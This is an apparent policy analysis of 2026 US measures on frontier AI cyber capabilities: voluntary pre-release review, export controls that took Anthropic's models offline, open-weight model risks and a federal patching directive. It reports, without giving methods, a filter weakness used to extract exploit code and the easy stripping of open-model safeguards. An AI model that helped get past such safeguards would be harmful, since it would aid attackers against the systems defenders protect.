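Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to show officials their strongest models before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

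### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

According to Roll Call (2026), the administration considered making reviews of new models mandatory but dropped the idea. Section 3 of the order Trump signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a voluntary scheme. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models perform in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

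Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with them to choose those partners. The public release may come well after that, so officials could have the model for more than 30 days before the public does. The order doesn't require the developer to take part or to fix what officials find.

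The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but it also stops outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

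The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Lawyers writing for Just Security, a site on national security law, point out that the president would have needed a statute to create such a system lawfully, and the order invoked none. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. It doesn't stop them from restricting a model under another law, as Commerce soon did.

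The order also covers patching, with a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes and an instruction to CISA to issue compulsory directives for federal systems.

### Prosecution as a deterrent

In section 4 of the order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. The section lists existing laws on identity-document fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and creates no new offences or penalties. The Congressional Research Service lists this task as ongoing, while nearly every other task in the order has a deadline of 30 or 60 days.

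It is unclear whether more prosecutions would deter novices, and neither the order nor the Congressional Research Service's explanation of it offers evidence. Deterrence depends on how likely would-be attackers think they are to be caught. Suppose 1,000 novices break into systems in a year and prosecutors charge 10 of them. If prosecutors charged 20 instead, each novice's risk would rise from 1% to 2%, which few would notice. Longer sentences would matter even less to novices who expect to get away with it.

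In some ways novices should be easier to deter than professionals. A student or an office worker has a career to lose, and a novice using a commercial agent leaves his account details and a log of his requests with the AI company. But a beginner may misjudge the risk or not realise he is committing a crime. An on-screen warning might do more to deter a teenager who lets an agent "test" his school's website than a court case he never hears about.

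Prosecutors also have to be able to reach the offender. If the Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites that autumn lives in China, a US indictment is unlikely to lead to a trial. An arrest does stop one offender for a while, but usually after the damage is done.

Prosecution burdens ordinary users much less than identity checks and filters do. The main risk is to security researchers who test a system without clear permission, because the same computer-crime law may apply to them.

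### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, on 9 June. Within three days, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers about a weakness in Fable's filter. The researchers had used the weakness to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

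Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which Commerce sends to tell a particular company that certain exports require a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a power over goods and technology at risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

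Both were novel uses of the law. An earlier rule had covered a model's weights, the copyable numbers that make up the model, but Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Commerce had also held, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use cloud software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Under the letter's reasoning, a Canadian who typed a question into Fable was receiving an American export. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

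Mayer Brown accepts that the models' capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for extending that concern to every foreign person. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress described the order as apparently a significant new use of export controls and raised questions about what it meant for other AI companies.

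### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreign national within the country as an export. That rule is workable for a factory that knows its engineers, but it is harder to apply to a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

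The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

An AI company typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which establishes citizenship. A Brazilian nurse working in Boston may appear American by all three, while an American student in Rome may appear Italian. If Anthropic had blocked foreign internet addresses, it would have cut off the student but not the nurse, the opposite of what the order required. Citizenship is even harder to establish for business customers, because a company's software may send requests on behalf of staff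 or clients whom Anthropic never sees.

Asking for documents would have taken time, and a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. If a service had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, even a check that wrongly passed only one foreign national in a thousand would give 50,000 people access without the required licence. Violations could carry criminal penalties, so shutting down was probably the only safe way to comply that evening.

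### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the danger, so the government's case has to be inferred from its legal grounds and later statements. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards kept the same abilities from Fable's users. Officials now knew of a weakness in those safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. An official who believed that had reason to act before a foreign intelligence service found a more serious weakness.

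Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and the results were minor. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Claude model. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could have repeated the comparison. If Anthropic was right, Chinese users could already get anything in the Amazon report that the order withheld from a Chinese model.

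This eases concern about the reported weakness more than concern about the next one. Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a way to unlock a wide range of Fable's attack abilities, but that somebody probably would eventually. It relied on monitoring to catch that person quickly. Officials could reasonably doubt that monitoring would be quick enough, but they would have the same doubt about every advanced model, and Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

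The company didn't dispute that government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and thought the order didn't meet that standard.

Pre-release testing did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, AISI and others in the weeks before launch, and that they spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found something that worried officials. A 30-day review under the executive order could also miss a weakness, so the government would still need an agreed process for handling problems found after release.

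### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and had committed to working with the government on standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

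The government brought back Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, first, while Fable stayed offline. This order was understandable because officials knew which organisations would use Mythos but could not know who would use Fable. In effect, they had replaced a nationality test with a list of trusted organisations, much like the one Anthropic had drawn up for Project Glasswing.

Four days later Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" for both models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic confirmed this the same day and restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. But it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos to more American and foreign partners, so the government evidently kept some influence over access after it stopped requiring a licence.

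The two sides described the agreement differently. Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique with the government's help, at the cost of flagging more harmless coding and debugging. It also made four broader commitments:

- To give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them.
- To tell the government quickly about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse.
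- To provide people and computing power for joint security research.
- To work with the government and other companies on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic presented these commitments partly as a continuation of work it was already doing, but Commerce treated cooperation as a condition. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That is hard to reconcile with the spirit of an executive order that had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier.

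It is also hard to judge how much safer Fable had become. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for taking the model offline looks weaker. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Outsiders therefore had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion.

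### The charge of political leverage

Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had really created involuntary preapproval, and that the action against Fable proved this. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

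The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, makes the strongest accusation of political motives in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August. It notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the department moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. It argues that a president with secret rules could give early access to friendly companies, or to his own party before an election. It gives no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos.

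On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for clearance to launch more widely. OpenAI was not in a fight with the administration comparable to Anthropic's, which suggests that the feud with Anthropic does not fully explain the government's actions. OpenAI did receive a request rather than a legal order like Anthropic's, but a request is harder to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's product.

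OpenAI complied, but argued in its announcement that government control of access should not become the long-term norm because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others (quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

By mid-July the government was also deciding which organisations could have early access to new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because choosing a model's first users is not quite the same as approving its release. But the practical effect may be the same for a company that can't launch without an agreed list.

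These facts could mean that officials acted against Anthropic for political reasons, or that the government was worried about a real capability and had no established way of dealing with it. Officials explained so little that outsiders can't tell which it was. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would make abuse easier to detect, though it might slow the government down in an emergency.

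### A poor fit for novice attackers

Lutnick's legal grounds for the order concerned foreign intelligence services. Nationality is at least relevant to that threat, although a spy can use an American's account. The order made little sense as a measure against novices, because a person's nationality does not indicate skill or intentions.

Suppose a model has a million users, of whom 600,000 are foreign nationals and 100 are attackers. Suppose also that attackers are equally common among foreign nationals and other users. A ban on foreign nationals would remove 60 attackers and 599,940 innocent people. Only one in 10,000 of those removed would be an attacker, the same proportion as if the company had removed users at random. The hypothetical misuse filter in the previous section, with about one correct flag in 100, was roughly a hundred times better than this at singling out attackers.

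In practice, the order cut off everyone who used Fable, including attackers. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, and one of them, Opus 4.6, had already solved every challenge in RAND's retest. In late June, a beginner attacking an unpatched server could still get much the same help as in May.

Defenders lost more, because Mythos 5 had abilities that the models on general sale lacked. They had had access for only three days, and Glasswing members presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover other models, but Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. American infrastructure companies on Lutnick's list could regain access after two weeks, while foreign defenders had to wait longer. The rules could also divide a team, since before the exemption of 26 June an American bank would have needed a licence to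 let an Indian engineer in its security department use Mythos.

Some of the disruption continued after the models returned. CyberScoop expected the new filter to make Fable even harder to use for defensive work, since it would block more routine coding requests. Anthropic said it would keep refining the filter to reduce false alarms, but in the meantime this response to the Amazon report was also disrupting ordinary programmers' work.

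### The voluntary framework since August

The White House finished the framework for pre-release testing by its August deadline but didn't publish it. An official confirmed this on 3 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it.

Public information about the framework comes mainly from people briefed at White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release, which makes sense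 because testing an early version may not reveal what the public will get.

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, as the order intended. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, so it was the kind of model the framework was meant for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Neither side published what officials had looked for or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

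Secrecy about the review framework also puts start-ups at a commercial disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. A start-up that doesn't know whether its next model will qualify for review can't budget for secure storage and a month's delay. The White House could publish the procedure without revealing the NSA's classified tests.

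The administration showed little interest in binding rules. On 1 October, *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reported that the director, Sean Cairncross, had warned against overregulating AI and called for closer cooperation with industry. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. AISI has since published tests of OpenAI's Astra models with their safeguards off, so some sharing with Britain evidently continues.

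The framework's focus on state-of-the-art models is probably its most important limit in dealing with novice attackers. Many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside it. Yet RAND's retest used models that were already on general sale and weaker than the best, and the criminals Anthropic caught in 2026 were using its ordinary models. If the government reviews only the strongest new models, it may get early warning of what novices will be able to do in a year, but it won't learn much about the safeguards on the models they are using now.

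## Open-weight models and resold access

Identity checks, misuse filters and pre-release reviews all depend on attackers needing a model that some company controls. The main objection is that attackers can get a model elsewhere. Britain's NCSC gave this objection some support in November 2026, when it explained why AI-assisted attacks had become so cheap. It said attackers were combining agent software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Illegal resellers sell access that belongs to someone else or that the AI company never agreed to have resold.

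### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, each request goes to computers under the company's control. The company can filter or record the request, close the account, or swap the model for a safer one. People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own machines without the developer knowing. If the developer later deletes the files from its website, their copies still work, and so do any they have passed on.

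Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the weights retain that training when they are released. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. CAISI, the US government's testing body, also found that users who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

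Open-weight models often have few safeguards to bypass. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the attack tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Z.ai took more care with its successor, GLM-5.3. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the refusal training still protects a downloaded copy. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple methods that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent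 with SaferAI's finding on the earlier model.

The lack of outside control is also why many honest people want open models. They can keep confidential files on their own computers, and no company can withdraw or change the model they rely on. Hugging Face, the software repository that OpenAI's models broke into in July, needed an open model to investigate the break-in. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme at the Aspen Institute, reports that safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for forensic analysis, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

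### How far open models trail

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

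In RAND's retest, Opus 4.6 and one other model solved every challenge that novices had failed to solve. RAND's challenges resemble AISI's short tasks more than its networks, so since about June anyone has probably been able to download a model good enough to solve most of them. Controls on American companies' models can't keep that level of ability from a novice willing to look for it.

The gap was similar in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with Mythos 5, which the US government had barred foreigners from using in June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed a full attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version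 that Mythos 5 never completed. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be luck, but the two models were clearly at a similar level. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

Neither model compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, and none of the networks had active defenders. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

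The research group Epoch AI combines many security tests into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. In May, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

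The best available estimate is that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in security work. The lag may be shorter for a skilled attacker, because the software around a model also affects what it can do. Aspen Digital describes a researcher who reproduced findings like those of Mythos using Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and better supporting software. The NCSC expects that in 2027 open models will match today's best closed ones, which include the OpenAI models that compromised Zero Energy.

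Most of the leading open models are Chinese, including six of the best seven by Aspen Digital's count in early July. The main Chinese developers include Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Europe's best-known open-weight developer is Mistral, in Paris. Among American companies, Amazon makes Ergo, and Cisco has released a family of small open models meant to help verified defenders find flaws in code.

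### What a six-month delay is worth

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop) that access controls "can only ever be a temporary solution". That seems right, but a temporary measure can still help. If open models trail closed ones by six months, a limited release gives selected defenders about six months before attackers can download something equivalent. The value of the delay is roughly the share of flaws defenders fix in that time.

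In an invented example, a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws that earlier models would have missed. Defenders learn of all of them at once and fix them at a steady rate:

| Repairs per month | Fixed after a four-month lag | Fixed after a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) |
| 120 | 480 (48%) | 720 (72%) |

In the extra two months, the slower defenders can make 100 repairs and the faster ones 240. If nobody fixes anything, the delay only postpones the attacks.

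Aspen Digital reports that in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 serious vulnerabilities. By 22 May, about six weeks after Anthropic announced the model, it had reported an estimated 530 of them to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 5% of the confirmed total. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. If repairs had continued at the same rate, maintainers would have patched about 240 vulnerabilities by then, or 15%. The rate may well have risen as more reports arrived, but several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

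Even those figures could be too optimistic, because a patch protects only the people who install it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee found that GLM-5.3 could create working exploits for about $1,000 each from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

A general release would have let many more defenders look for flaws, although attackers would have been looking too. If maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as people find them, the extra defenders would help less, because they would mostly add to the backlog. That favours limited releases, at least for software that volunteers maintain. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays at six months, each new closed model also gives defenders another six months to deal with the flaws that only it can find, on top of any left over from the last round.

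### Testing before publication

One proposal is to test open models before their developers publish the weights. The British and American governments already do some of this testing. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights. The testers found K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models.

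Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but voluntarily held back the weights because the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than the company had planned, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). It published the weights two weeks later, after an additional safety evaluation. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

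These tests are possible partly because developers often offer a model through their own service before they publish its files. With K3.1 Pro, the gap ran from October to November. A foreign government can use that time to test the model and warn organisations what to expect, but it can't stop publication. Only China could compel Moonshot or Z.ai to keep a model closed, and the White House's voluntary review framework reportedly covers only closed models.

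The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down. Developers cannot shut down a model once other people have copies of it. If the bill applied to open-weight models, it would in effect forbid publishing them. American law could bind American developers, but Chinese companies could continue to publish models that novices could use.

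Aspen Digital also mentions reports in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. A ban would probably keep most law-abiding American companies from using them, but criminals already breaking computer-crime law would have little reason to obey it.

A few weeks of testing affects legitimate users very little. Researchers get the model slightly later, and a small developer may have to pay for an evaluation or wait for a government laboratory to do one. A ban would harm legitimate users far more. Small firms would lose some of the cheapest capable models, researchers could no longer lawfully inspect them, and people who want to keep their data away from AI companies would have fewer alternatives. Under a ban, Hugging Face would have had to find another model during an emergency.

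### Duties on companies that host open models

Many people who use open models don't download them but pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has, so a novice would probably have to rent access. The host can then filter and record the novice's requests, much as OpenAI or Anthropic would.

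Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before it offers the model to outside customers, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. This rule covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, but not the small, careless hosts that a criminal would choose.

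A government could extend the duty, including screening requests and closing abusive accounts, to every host in its territory. It could inspect and fine domestic companies but would have much less power over hosts abroad. A novice refused in London could open an account with a host in another country within minutes, unless governments agreed on common rules or persuaded payment companies to cut off hosts that ignored the rules. The novice could also run a smaller model on a home computer, and such models will keep improving.

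If hosts had to screen requests, researchers would again face the refusals that led many of them to open models. Small firms would probably pay more. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so open models might remain cheaper than closed ones even with an expensive screening system. A small host could struggle to build such a system, however. Users would also lose privacy because the host would have to examine their requests. A bank could avoid this by buying its own machines, but a two-person law firm probably could not.

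### Customer checks by resellers

Lawful resellers include cloud companies and businesses that build products on somebody else's model. A broader version of OpenAI's limits on resale would require every reseller to know who its customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024, which would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

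An AI company can enforce such a condition across borders better than a government can, because it can cut off a reseller in any country. But this doesn't help much with illegal resellers, whose customers pay them partly to avoid questions. Some of the access they sell is stolen. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight had found stolen access keys being used to run an automatic hacking tool sold on criminal forums. Forum discussion of AI agents had also risen by 67%, though this is a poor measure of attacks.

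Resold access is still easier to control than an open model. The buyer avoids the identity check, but his requests go to the AI company, whose filters can block them and whose investigators can cancel the key. Cancelling it may cut off all of the reseller's customers at once. But those customers, some of them innocent, appear to the company as one account. AI companies can reduce theft by limiting where a key works, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, and their own customers can set spending limits to notice unusual use.

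Requiring lawful resellers to check their customers' identities would cost small firms the most. A start-up that sells a homework helper built on a commercial model might have to collect identity documents from schoolchildren. Researchers who work under pseudonyms, and people who use an intermediary to keep their names from the AI company, would lose their anonymity. A more proportionate rule would require checks only for access to the security abilities that AI companies withhold from ordinary users.

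### No restriction and more defence

Ji and Lohn argue that the only long-term solution is to invest in defence. They want organisations to measure their exposure, test how their systems perform under attack and recover faster. They think the US government should lead this work, because AI companies can find flaws and write patches but can't make sure that a fragile, understaffed power plant installs them safely.

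Aspen Digital proposes that CISA give critical infrastructure operators a catalogue of useful open and closed models, with worked examples, training and help checking results. It warns that providing models alone would produce more reports than people could assess. This is consistent with Anthropic's scans of open-source software, which produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities that people then had to sort.

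Repairing vulnerable systems instead of restricting models needs no cooperation from Beijing, since each country can protect its own systems. Researchers, small firms and privacy-minded users keep the tools they have, while taxpayers and the organisations themselves pay for the repairs. But repairs take time, and dropping access controls immediately would give attackers the strongest closed models before defenders had finished. A government can fund repairs and still support a limited release, so the argument for defence is a better reason to fund repairs than to abolish every control.

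### Do controls still stop the least determined?

Supporters of access controls can argue that many novices won't switch to open models, even if skilled attackers will. To get around a refusal from ChatGPT, a teenager has to learn that another model would help, find a host for it and connect it to agent software. Each step is easy for a programmer, but some beginners will give up.

The forum study by Hughes and colleagues supports this view through its conclusion about safeguards and its finding that newcomers were still struggling with AI in 2026, even though capable open models were available. But its data ended on 10 July, before Z.ai and Moonshot published their strongest models, and didn't cover people who gave up before finding a criminal forum.

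The NCSC's finding suggests the opposite, as do the attacks that autumn on more than 1,200 websites, in which the operator used DeepSeek's models alongside Claude. These cases show that some attackers switch models, but they don't show how many others gave up.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from April, since little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. The wave is weak evidence against open models in particular, because closed models find vulnerabilities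 too, and a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first.

Researchers could test the claim about novices more directly by giving beginners a commercial agent that refuses attack requests, letting them look for another model, and counting how many find one and complete the task. But the result would soon be out of date, because companies keep making open models easier to install and use.

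## The three-day patching rule for US federal agencies

A patch protects a system equally well whether the attacker uses Claude or an open-weight model run at home. On 10 June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. It requires federal civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous vulnerabilities within three days and lets them postpone fixing many of the others.

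### Legal force and stated reason

A binding operational directive is a security order that federal law requires agencies to follow. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) doesn't apply to national security systems or to certain systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies operate. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by AFCEA, said the agency's authority extends only to the federal civilian executive branch, so companies, hospitals and state governments may follow the rule but don't have to.

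CISA's main argument is that attackers already exploit unpatched flaws, and that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. The speed of the PaperCut attacks that autumn supported this prediction. CISA issued the directive eight days after Executive Order 14409 required it to make such rules.

The directive replaced two older ones. The first, from 2019, covered systems reachable from the internet and gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical and 30 days for those rated high. The second, from 2021, created the KEV catalog, CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. According to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) by Tenable, which sells security software, agencies had 14 days to fix recent flaws on the list and six months for older ones. SecurityWeek reports that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing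 a deadline.

Under the 2021 rule, agencies had the same deadline to patch a listed flaw on a public website as on a machine that no outsider could reach. The new directive sets different deadlines for the two.

### Four questions and sixteen deadlines

An agency finds its deadline by answering four questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines:

- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog?
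- Is the system publicly exposed? It is if people without a login, or people the agency has no reason to trust, can reach it over a public network such as the internet. The machine's physical location doesn't matter.
- Is the attack automatable? Attackers must be able to reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting the flaw.
- Does the exploit give total or partial control? Total means complete control of the vulnerable software, or access to all the information on the system.

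CISA publishes the answer to every question except the one about exposure, which depends on how each agency sets up its systems. The table gives the deadline for each combination of answers. The two rows in each pair differ only in whether attackers can automate the attack.

| In KEV catalog | Publicly exposed | Control | Automatable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | No | Next upgrade |
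| No | No | Partial | Yes | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | No | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Total | Yes | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | No | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | Yes | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | No | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | No | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | Yes | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | No | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | Yes | 3 days and intrusion check |
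| Yes | Yes | Partial | No | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | No | 3 days and intrusion check |
| Yes | Yes | Total | Yes | 3 days and intrusion check |

"Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away. The intrusion check, which CISA calls forensic triage, is a search for signs that somebody has already broken in.

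Agencies must fix every flaw in the catalog within 14 days, so the new rule is at least as strict as the 2021 rule for these flaws. A listed flaw that gives an attacker total control is due in 14 days if the system isn't exposed and the attack can't be automated, so Tenable overstates the rule when it says that all such flaws are due in three days. Some unlisted flaws may get more time than before. Agencies now have 60 days to fix an unlisted flaw on an exposed system if it gives partial control and the attack can't be automated, while the 2019 rule allowed 30 days for a high-severity flaw.

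### One flaw, three deadlines

Suppose an agency sells fishing permits through a public website. Someone discloses a flaw that lets attackers take total control of the server with an attack they can automate. The flaw isn't in the KEV catalog, so the agency has three days to fix it.

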